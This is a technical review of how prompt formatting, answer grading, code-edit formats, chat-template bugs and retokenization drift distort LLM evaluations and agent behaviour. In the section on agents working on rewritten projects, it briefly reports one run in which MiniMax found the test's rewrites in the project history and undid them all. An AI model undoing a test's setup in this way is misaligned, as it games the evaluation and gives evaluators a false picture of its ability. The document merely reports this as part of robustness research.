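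Most of the 53 tasks use ordinary text such as stories and online comments. Five are technical and use multiple-choice questions from the mathematics dataset MathQA. The table shows the best and worst accuracy the search found on these five.

| Task number | LLaMA-2-70B, best | LLaMA-2-70B, worst | GPT-3.5, best | GPT-3.5, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1419 | 24% | 23% | 24% | 20% |
| 1420 | 26% | 22% | 24% | 9% |
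| 1421 | 28% | 21% | 30% | 1% |
| 1423 | 25% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 1678 | 21% | 21% | 24% | 9% |

These questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%. LLaMA-2-70B was hardly better than that in any format, so its score had little room to drop. GPT-3.5 did far worse than guessing with some formats, probably because of the scoring method. For LLaMA, the program used ranking, which takes the permitted answer with the highest probability. OpenAI's interface didn't give full access to the probabilities, so for GPT-3.5 the program used prefix matching, which requires the output to begin with the expected answer. When GPT-3.5 scored 1%, most of its outputs probably began with something else. In the four tasks with the largest gaps, the worst format put the option labels in square brackets and the best put them in round brackets.

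Sclar and colleagues also tested which parts of a format affect accuracy on their own. They ran LLaMA-2-7B with 500 formats on each of 31 tasks and counted the tasks in which two values of the same feature gave clearly different accuracies, meaning that the middle halves of the two accuracy distributions didn't overlap.

| Feature | Examples | Tasks with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering style | 1, A, a, I | 45% |
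| Separator after a field name | colon, dash, line break | 43% |
| Divider between fields | comma, line break | 29% |
| Casing of field names | Passage, PASSAGE | 3% |
| Brackets around option labels | (A), [A] | 0% |
| Space between a name and its number | none, one, tab | 0% |

A feature near the bottom of the table can still affect accuracy in a particular combination of features. On one task, changing `COMMENT` and `ANSWER` to lowercase raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. But a format that worked better for one model often didn't for another. The same one of two formats was better for both LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

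### Plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON

Changing the markup alters a template more than changing a colon does. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) wrote whole prompts in plain text, Markdown, YAML (a format that shows structure by indentation) and JSON. They tested four OpenAI models from 2023. The table shows the share of HumanEval's 164 Python problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

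| Model | Plain text | Markdown | YAML | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June | 40.2% | 54.3% | 42.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k, June | 37.2% | 48.2% | 37.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4 32k, June | 76.2% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, November | 82.9% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 86.6% |

JSON was the best format for GPT-3.5 and by far the worst for the older version of GPT-4. When the prompt was in JSON, the older GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing the program. The 54-point drop therefore came from failing to finish the task and is little evidence of how well the model could program.

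For the newer GPT-4, scores with the best and worst formats differed by six problems, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The test compared the highest and lowest scores, chosen after the results were in, which makes a significant difference easier to find. Not finding one is therefore fairly good evidence that the format mattered little on this task. The format mattered more on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the same model scored 81.3% with Markdown and 73.9% with JSON.

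No format was best on every test, even for a single model. In another test, models had to reconstruct a Python function from five examples of its input and output. GPT-3.5 scored 15.9% with plain text, which had been its worst format on HumanEval, and 5.2% with Markdown. The newer GPT-4 scored between 20.1% and 20.7% in all four formats.

The paper's abstract reports that GPT-3.5's performance in translating code between programming languages varied by up to 40%, but the largest gap in the detailed results was from 66.5 to 78.4, a relative difference of about 18%. These scores also measure how closely the wording of a translation matches a reference program, so a correct translation with different variable names loses points.

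The four versions of a prompt weren't always worded identically. In the examples that He and colleagues print, the plain-text prompt says "The following sentence is from a financial document", while the others tell the model that it "will be given" such a sentence. Because of these slight differences, the scores don't completely isolate the effect of the markup.

### One character between examples

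Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 of them, including the line break, comma and hash sign. The table shows the results on MMLU, and its last column shows the spread on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | Spread, MMLU | Spread, ARC-Challenge |
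|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (`&`) | 18.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (`!`) | 30.8% (`?`) | 29.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (`!`) | 40.1% (`$`) | 25.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (`!`) | 64.2% (`)`) | 16.1 points | 2.6 points |

The paper's summary gives 23.5 points for Qwen because it omits the score for the dollar sign. GPT-4o's spread on MMLU was even larger, from 78.6% with `@` to 33.0% with `?`. The researchers could make any of the models they compared rank first by choosing the separator.

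These separators are less natural than they sound, because the character replaces the line break between two examples. The answer to one example then runs into the next question, as in `B?Which planet`. A question mark there could suggest that the answer is in doubt.

Fragmented words can't explain the drops. Under a pattern like GPT-4o's, the separator joins the first word of the next question, as in `B` `?Which`, so the change affects only a token or two per example. In *Broken Tokens?*, cutting the whole prompt into random tokens reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's score by less than 7%, far less than the drop the separator caused here in a model of the same family. Su and colleagues suggest that a good separator helps the model find the relevant example. In a lookup task, Llama-3.1-8B's attention to the correct entry was 25% higher when the entries were separated by line breaks instead of spaces.

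Telling the model which separator the prompt uses raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%. It raised the two Llama models' scores by only about three points.

Su and colleagues also tried to reduce this sensitivity by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on conversations with varied separators, and report that this didn't help. But their comparison model, fine-tuned on the same data with ordinary line breaks, scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with all 30 separators, so there was almost no sensitivity left to remove. The paper gives no scores for this model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear why the separators had so little effect, but large separator effects are evidently not universal even among small models.

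### How scoring can create a drop

A template can change how a model words its answer without changing which answer it gives. If the grading program recognises only some wordings, the score falls anyway. Suppose a model's true accuracy is A and the program rejects a share f of its correct answers. If the program never accepts a wrong answer, the measured accuracy is

A × (1 − f)

A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 76% in a format where f is 5% and 56% in one where f is 30%. The 20-point drop would come entirely from the grading. If f were the same in both formats, the scores would be too low but equal.

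Sclar and colleagues compared two prompt templates that differed only in the colons after the field names. The task was to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Their paper scores the pair with both methods, apparently using LLaMA-2-7B each time.

| Template | Ranking | Prefix matching |
|---|---|---|
| `passage:` and `answer:` | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| `passage` and `answer` | 82.6% | 33.2% |

Removing the colons raised accuracy by 78 points under one method and lowered it by 28 under the other, so neither score can directly measure how well the model understood the passages. In general, prefix matching produced larger spreads, with medians of 12 to 28 points depending on the model. For the Falcon models, accuracy under prefix matching correlated strongly (at least 0.93) with how often the output began with any permitted answer, right or wrong.

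In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that grading errors account for much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models with twelve templates per benchmark and scored the answers in two ways. The standard method ranked the answer options for multiple-choice questions, and for open questions it used rules to extract the answer and compare it with the reference. The second method used Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

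Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when graded by ranking, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point when graded by the judge. Some templates included an instruction to reply with a phrase such as "Your choice:" followed by the label. A model that follows this instruction starts its reply with "Your", so the probability of a bare "A" or "B" in that position may be a poor guide to the answer it would give.

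The next table shows how similar the models' rankings were across templates. A correlation of 1 means the ranking never changed. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. It gives the share of questions that received the same verdict under all twelve templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, standard scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Same verdict for all templates |
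|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, were already stable because its grading program simplifies formulas and checks whether they are equivalent. A language-model judge is therefore unnecessary where good grading rules exist.

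Correct grading evidently stabilises the average score more than the results on individual problems. With human grading, GPT-4.1-mini's average scores barely changed between templates, but on 32% of the MATH problems it was right with some templates and wrong with others. Any single surface change would affect far fewer problems, because the test compared twelve templates that differed in their worked examples as well as their formatting.

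Most of the twelve templates also reword the instruction, so the study tests more than formatting. Its results are still relevant to older findings because it includes Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is from the same generation as the models in FormatSpread. For that model, grading with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

The same doubt applies to the separator study. The standard software that Su and colleagues used compares the probabilities of single letters for MMLU and of complete answers for ARC-Challenge, which may be why the spreads on ARC-Challenge were so much smaller. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge in their study and 83% in Hua and colleagues'. The prompts differed as well, but the test procedure clearly mattered far more than the separator did.

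The standard program couldn't read GPT-4o's answers, so Su and colleagues wrote their own text pattern to find the chosen letter. The pattern doesn't allow for bold answers, such as `**B**`, or for a colon after the letter. If a question mark between examples led GPT-4o to use either format more often, its score would fall even if its choices stayed the same. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether this happened, but 33% is suspiciously close to chance for a model that reached 78.6% on the same questions.

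### Correct mathematics marked wrong

Mathematical answers are especially easy to misgrade because one value has so many spellings. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, list these among the differences that can defeat a rule-based grader:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Interval and inequality |
| f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x | Spaces |
| 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 | Combined and separate solutions |
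| 2:1 | 2/1 | Ratio and fraction |
| 10³ | 1000 | Power and number |
| 1.27% | 1.3% | Rounding |

To measure how often grading programs reject correct answers, researchers had a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. They kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required box but that Prime Verifier, a widely used grading program, had marked wrong. Two language models then checked these answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. People reviewed 200 of those 87,000 and found one mistake.

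The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this as 38% of all the model's responses. The model wrote more than a million answers, so the program wrongly rejected fewer than 9% of them. The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the two answers, as when the reference reads "Any odd number of participants" and the model writes "odd". Formatting and notation were the next most common causes.

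A lenient grader makes the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. The two values in the table's last pair aren't equal, and whether 1.3% deserves credit depends on the precision required. In another of the paper's examples, the reference contains two sequences of five numbers and the model's answer omits one of the ten.

These errors also affect training, because developers use the same programs to reward correct answers. A program that rejects inequalities would train a model to avoid them, which could make the model more sensitive to notation. TinyV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks answers that the rule-based program rejects. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7% on a set of hard-to-grade problems after training with TinyV and 58.6% after training without it. On ordinary MATH problems, the scores were 73.4% and 72.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

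A formatting change causes an artificial drop in scores only if the grader fails more often after the change. Xu and colleagues measured how often a grader fails with one kind of prompt, so their figures don't show whether this happens.

### Which results the objection affects

The objection is strongest against prefix matching and single-letter ranking of chat models. It therefore casts doubt on the GPT-3.5 results in FormatSpread and on most of the MMLU results for separators. TokSuite also compares the probabilities of fixed options, but the problem is probably smaller there because its models only continue text and never learned to introduce an answer with a polite phrase. The physics test that found almost no difference between LaTeX and plain text was graded by a language model, which fits the view that grading by meaning reduces apparent sensitivity.

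Code benchmarks that run the model's program do not have this kind of error, because any program that gives the right outputs passes. The HumanEval results of He and colleagues were graded this way, as were the results of ReCode and TOKDRIFT. The drops in those studies need another explanation, such as unfamiliar text, a bad token boundary or random variation.

Before the test software can run a program, it has to extract it from the model's reply, which may also contain Markdown markers, an explanation or a second version of the code. If a JSON prompt leads the model to reply in JSON, the program arrives as a quoted string with its line breaks written as `\n`. Software that expects plain Python would then report a syntax error even if the program is correct. Researchers can detect this by counting syntax errors and empty extractions separately for each format and reading a sample of them.

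No extraction method, however, could have recovered the older GPT-4's missing programs, because the model never wrote them. Whether an unreadable answer counts as a failure also depends on how it will be used. A person can easily understand "the answer is B", but software that accepts only the letter would reject it.

### Grading in 2026

Some evaluations from 2026, such as *A, B, C, or Stable?*, report unreadable answers separately. Others, such as TokSuite, avoid them by never asking the model to write an answer.

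Language-model judges also work from prompts, so researchers have begun to test them too. *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how sensitive judges are to the wording of their instructions. A study that replaces text matching with a judge should therefore use the same judge prompt for all formats and check a sample of the verdicts by hand for each format.

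## Formatting failures in coding agents and deployed systems

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model search, edit and test a software project over many steps. Formatting can cause the model to misread the project's code, or prevent the agent's software from parsing the model's output. Parsing failures are easier to trace, because a parser either accepts a string or rejects it.

### Agents working on rewritten projects

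Mahmud and colleagues tested whether agents still fix reported bugs after harmless changes to the surrounding code. They ran two agent programs, the simple mini-SWE agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, each with four models: Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The 54 tasks came from real software projects in the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each agent worked 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions.

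Most of the 14 kinds of rewrite go well beyond formatting, and none changes only white space. The mildest swaps the two sides of a comparison, so that `a < b` becomes `b > a`. Others rename variables, add code that never runs, or split a quoted string in two. Two kinds add unused strings or methods containing words from the bug report, as decoys. Each rewritten version combined three kinds, so the results don't show the effect of any single kind.

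Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of that drop. The other three models lost about 0.3 points on average in the same setting.

Which models lost the most depended on the agent program. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points and MiniMax lost 2.7 in mini-SWE agent, but in OpenCode Qwen lost 5.5 and MiniMax lost 0.5. Opus's drops may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose tasks that it had already solved in their original form. New baseline runs correct for tasks that Opus first solved by luck, but not for tasks whose original code happened to suit it.

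The rewrites raised token costs more consistently than they lowered success rates. In successful runs, token costs rose by 4.0% to 22.9% across all eight combinations on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, they rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE agent.

The researchers also read 20 of the agents' logs. In one, Opus searched for a word from the bug report and was misled by decoy strings. In another, Kimi attributed a failed test to a harmless split string and submitted a wrong fix. MiniMax once found the rewrites in the project's history and undid them all before making its final changes.

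These results are at best a rough guide to the effect of formatting alone. Extra spaces are easier to ignore than decoy methods, so their average effect is probably smaller. But extra spaces, like split strings, can make a literal text search fail. An agent that searches for `max_depth=3` won't find `max_depth = 3`.

### LaTeX and code inside JSON

Developers often prompt a model to answer in JSON so that a program can read the result. JSON uses the backslash to introduce special characters, such as `\n` for a line break, while LaTeX uses it to introduce commands. To put a LaTeX command in a JSON string, a model has to write each backslash twice.

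If the answer is one half, the LaTeX is `\frac{1}{2}` and the correct JSON is `{"answer": "\\frac{1}{2}"}`. The parser turns the two backslashes into one and returns the original command. With a single backslash, it reads `\f` as a form feed, an invisible control character. The answer becomes that character followed by `rac{1}{2}`, and the parser reports no error.

| Written in the JSON string | What the parser returns |
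|---|---|
| `\\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}`, as intended |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | A form feed and `rac{1}{2}` |
| `\times` | A tab and `imes` |
| `\sqrt{3}` | An error, because `\s` has no meaning in JSON |
| `\\\\frac{1}{2}` | `\\frac{1}{2}`, with one backslash too many |

*When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured how often small models give usable answers, meaning answers that are both correct and readable as JSON. With a short prompt that asked for JSON and suggested LaTeX, Llama 3.1 8B produced valid JSON for 47.4% of the problems in MATH, and 8.5% of its answers were usable. With a prompt from an automatic optimiser, which included instructions to write fractions as `3/4` and roots as `sqrt(5)`, valid JSON rose to 77.9% and usable answers to 39.0%.

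Parsing errors explain only part of this gain, because accuracy among answers in valid JSON also rose, from about 18% to 50%. Some of the earlier failures may have been silent corruptions like the form feed, which a parser accepts but a grader doesn't recognise. (The paper gives `\times` as an example of invalid JSON, but a standard parser reads the `\t` as a tab.) The optimiser could also change other parts of the prompt, so avoiding LaTeX may not explain the whole improvement.

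Markdown caused an even larger loss on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o put every JSON answer inside a Markdown code block, so a strict parser could read none of them. A more lenient program scored 88.4% of Gemma's answers and 95.7% of GPT-4o's as correct. After the optimiser added an instruction to leave out the code block, the share of usable answers rose from zero to 87.4% for Gemma and 95.2% for GPT-4o. Removing the code block automatically would also have worked.

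Developers can instead force a model to write valid JSON by blocking any token that would break the syntax. When Galeone and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, only 15% to 52% of the answers were usable, and generation took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as ordinary generation. This method also can't prevent every LaTeX error, since `\frac` is valid inside a JSON string but the parser reads `\f` as a form feed character.

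Program code has the same problem with backslashes, quotation marks and line breaks. A Python program that prints a line break contains `\n` inside a quoted string, which JSON must write as `\\n`. If the model writes `\n`, the JSON parser puts an actual line break inside the quoted string, and Python usually reports a syntax error.

In 2024, the developer of Aider, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, compared how well models code when they return their answers in Markdown and in JSON. *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (Willison, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 60.5% of the tests with Markdown and 54.1% with JSON. DeepSeek-Coder V2 fell from 60.6% to 51.1%, while the May 2024 version of GPT-4o fell only from 60.0% to 59.6%. Errors in escaping code for JSON may not be the only cause. In Aider's earlier *GPT code editing benchmarks*, complex output formats seemed to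 make GPT models write worse code as well as break the format more often.

### Edit formats and exact matching

An agent can change one line of a long file without writing out the whole file. In a search-and-replace edit, the model copies the old text and writes the new text, and a program replaces the old with the new. The edit fails if the program can't find the old text in the file.

Suppose a file contains `total += price * count`, but the model writes the text to be replaced as `total += price*count`. A program that requires an exact match will reject the edit, even if the new code is correct. Copying a tab as spaces or leaving out a space at the end of a line has the same result. The edit can also fail if the old text is copied correctly but appears twice in the file, because the edit doesn't specify which copy to replace.

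A unified diff, the format the version-control program Git uses, marks the lines to remove and add. It locates them by line number and usually includes a few unchanged lines around them. Aider switched GPT-4 Turbo to a form of this format in 2023. Aider said it made the change because the model had been leaving out code and writing comments such as "add logic here", not because of failed matches. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* reports that the model scored only 20% on 89 tasks with search-and-replace and did much better with diffs.

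*To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared formats more systematically by training a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each one. The table shows the average share of problems each copy solved on the first attempt across five Python tests.

| Edit format | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Whole program written out | 57.1% |
| Unified diff, located by line number | 33.2% |
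| The same, with line numbers shown in the input | 37.7% |
| Located by as little surrounding text as possible | 45.7% |
| Located by at least three lines of surrounding text | 54.4% |
| Whole functions replaced | 57.3% |

Line numbers reduced accuracy the most, even when the model could see them. Short pieces of surrounding text reduced it less, and the researchers suggest that isolated fragments of code are unnatural for models to write. Replacing whole functions removed the loss. Their program relaxed its matching of white space and blank lines when it found no exact match, so these scores don't show how much white space differences would lower accuracy under strict matching.

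A search-and-replace edit can fail even when it copies the old text exactly, because that text may appear more than once in the file. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) used a program to generate such edits from known correct solutions, and 11 of 97 failed, all for this reason. Unified diffs generated the same way all worked, because the program could calculate line numbers exactly.

Edit format seems to matter less for larger models. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found comparable results for whole files and search-and-replace with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on Aider's benchmark. Unified diffs used more tokens than whole files because they repeat the old code next to the new.

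None of these comparisons shows how many edits failed only because of white space. Aider's later benchmark of 225 exercises comes closer by reporting "edit format accuracy", which Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* defines as the share of problems on which a model follows the required format. This measure distinguishes format errors from wrong programs, but not misplaced spaces from other format errors.

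Tolerant matching is the usual remedy, but it carries a risk in Python. If the model copied the old lines with the wrong indentation, its new lines probably have the same error. Inserting them unchanged can move a statement out of its loop, so the program applying the edit should also correct the new text's indentation.

### Errors in chat templates

A chat template turns a conversation's list of messages into a single text for the chat model to read. It adds special tokens that mark where each turn begins and who is speaking. The model learned to answer in this exact layout, so the software that runs the model has to reproduce it.

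Qwen2.5's template, for example, ends the prompt with a special token, the word `assistant` and a line break. If the software omitted the line break, the model would have to start its answer at a point where no answer in its training examples started. It might generate the missing line break, or it might continue badly, as in the prompt boundary problem.

A larger omission broke tool use in Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when it ran in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. A tool call is a request from the model to run a program, such as a web search. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that, on a benchmark of 4,000 requests, the model produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 in vLLM.

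The post's author traced the failures to three faults:

- vLLM didn't pass on the setting that adds the opening of the model's turn, which consists of the word `assistant` between two special tokens. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of answering.
- vLLM converted empty messages into lists, and the template copied the code for the list into the prompt as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`.
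- vLLM's parser rejected tool calls labelled `search:2` because it expected `functions.search:2`. Malformed labels earlier in a conversation could lead the model to write more of them.

After changes to the template, valid tool calls rose to 1,007 according to the final results table, or 971 according to the post's text. More than 300 calls still failed validation, partly because the model tried to use tools that weren't included in the request.

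Another known fault is a doubled start token. Input to many models should begin with one special token. Llama 3's template already contains it, but the tokenizer adds another unless the software prevents this, which shifts every later token by one position. *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* fixed one cause in llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. The program also warns users when a prompt begins with two start tokens, and one user described getting this warning with a version of Llama 3 8B in the forum thread *about bos token*. Neither report measures the extra token's effect on accuracy.

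Model makers also release faulty files. Microsoft published Phi-4 with an error in its tokenizer definition and a smaller one in its chat template. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison reports that he had noticed stray end-of-turn markers after the model's answers before two outside developers found the cause.

In 2026, a user reported in *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?* that the template vLLM recommended for Google's Gemma 4 left out the model's reasoning during tool calls. Removing the template option fixed the problem for that user.

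Most templates produce text that a tokenizer then splits, but Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, comes with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM's version of the program keeps the special tokens separate and treats anything supplied by a user or tool as ordinary text. A user therefore can't end the turn by typing something that looks like an end-of-turn marker. Other software still has to implement the same program correctly.

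### Retokenization drift

A model can generate a word as a sequence of tokens that its tokenizer would never produce from the same text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives an example in which a model generates "HAVING" as `H` `AVING`, but the tokenizer later splits the same text into `HAV` `ING`. Developers call this retokenization drift, and it can occur whenever software stores a model's output as text and feeds it back to the model.

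Tool calls add further changes because the software converts each call into a data object and later writes it out again, perhaps with different spacing or argument order. The chat template can also change earlier turns. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) checked templates from 19 model families to see whether adding a tool's result left the earlier tokens unchanged. Only Qwen3's failed, because it put an empty reasoning block in the model's latest turn and removed it once a tool result followed. Changing one line of the template fixed this.

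In ordinary use, changing token boundaries alone probably does little harm. It usually replaces an unusual sequence with the canonical one, which models handle best, and *Broken Tokens?* found that instruction-tuned models tolerate even heavily altered tokens fairly well. Special tokens are more fragile. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a format in which a special token marks the section of an answer. If a misplaced marker ends up in the stored text, the server later reads it as ordinary characters, and the faulty turn is included in every subsequent request.

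Drift matters more in reinforcement learning, where training makes the tokens in rewarded answers more likely. If the software has retokenized an answer, training adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't choose. Hugging Face warns that this makes the training signal "completely unreliable". *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, says that an uncorrected mismatch degrades the model.

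Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often drift occurs. They had four models write 2,048 answers in each of three settings, converted the answers to text and tokenized them again. The table shows the share of answers whose tokens changed.

| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
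| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

Only the smallest model was affected often, and even then few tokens changed in each answer. In every setting, the changed tokens made up at most 0.08% of the total.

Dong and Qin tested how sensitive training is to tokenization by splitting tokens in two without changing the text. Splitting one token per answer, or about one in 25, changed a single training update 56% as much as replacing the whole batch of examples. The change was partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so the effects could add up over a long training run.

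They then trained models on GSM8K with a tenth of the tokens split, more than a hundred times the highest rate they had observed in practice. Models trained on the original tokens finished with higher scores in 14 of 18 pairs. Their average advantage was 1.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 3.8). Dropping two pairs under a rule set in advance made the difference statistically significant, but that rule was biased towards the original tokens. Drift in plain text is therefore unlikely to explain a large training failure by itself.

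Changes to tool calls could matter more, because they alter the text too. Writing a tool call out again changed the text in all nine cases that Dong and Qin constructed. They didn't measure how this affects training.

The remedy is to store the tokens the model generated instead of reconstructing them from text. vLLM added an option to return token numbers along with the text, and the server in *Miles v0.1* saves them after each turn. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a terminal, also keeps the original tokens, partly because rewritten tool calls have different white space. Storing tokens doesn't help when an agent replaces part of a conversation with a summary. The summary is new text, so Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to that point as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows.

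### What reports from real use can show

Reports from deployed systems involve real requests and complete software, and they reveal faults that benchmark designers would be unlikely to invent, such as the list that vLLM copied into Kimi K2's prompts. But several things usually change at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused the failure.

Of the three faults, the evidence is strongest for Kimi K2's missing turn marker. Building the correct prompt separately and sending it directly to the model removed most of the failures. The final count of valid tool calls was measured after several fixes, so it doesn't show how much each fix contributed.

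A discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, *Qwen3.5 Tool Calling finally fixed (possibly)*, shows why a fix should be compared with the software without it. One user installed a proposed fix for vLLM and thought that tool calls had improved. Another user tested the software with and without the fix, and the 122-billion-parameter model scored 100% on the tool test without crashing both times. An unrelated update may already have solved the problem.

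Published cases are also selective, so they can't show how common these faults are. Developers are more likely to write about a dramatic fault than to report that a missing space made no difference. Companies that run models for customers also have a commercial interest in what they publish. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap*, for example, presents its checks for template mismatches as a reason to trust its service.

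Outsiders usually can't inspect the final prompt tokens of a closed model, so they can't tell a template error from a model failure. The 2026 reports cover Kimi K3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which all have downloadable weights. The newest closed model that Mahmud and colleagues tested was Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025.
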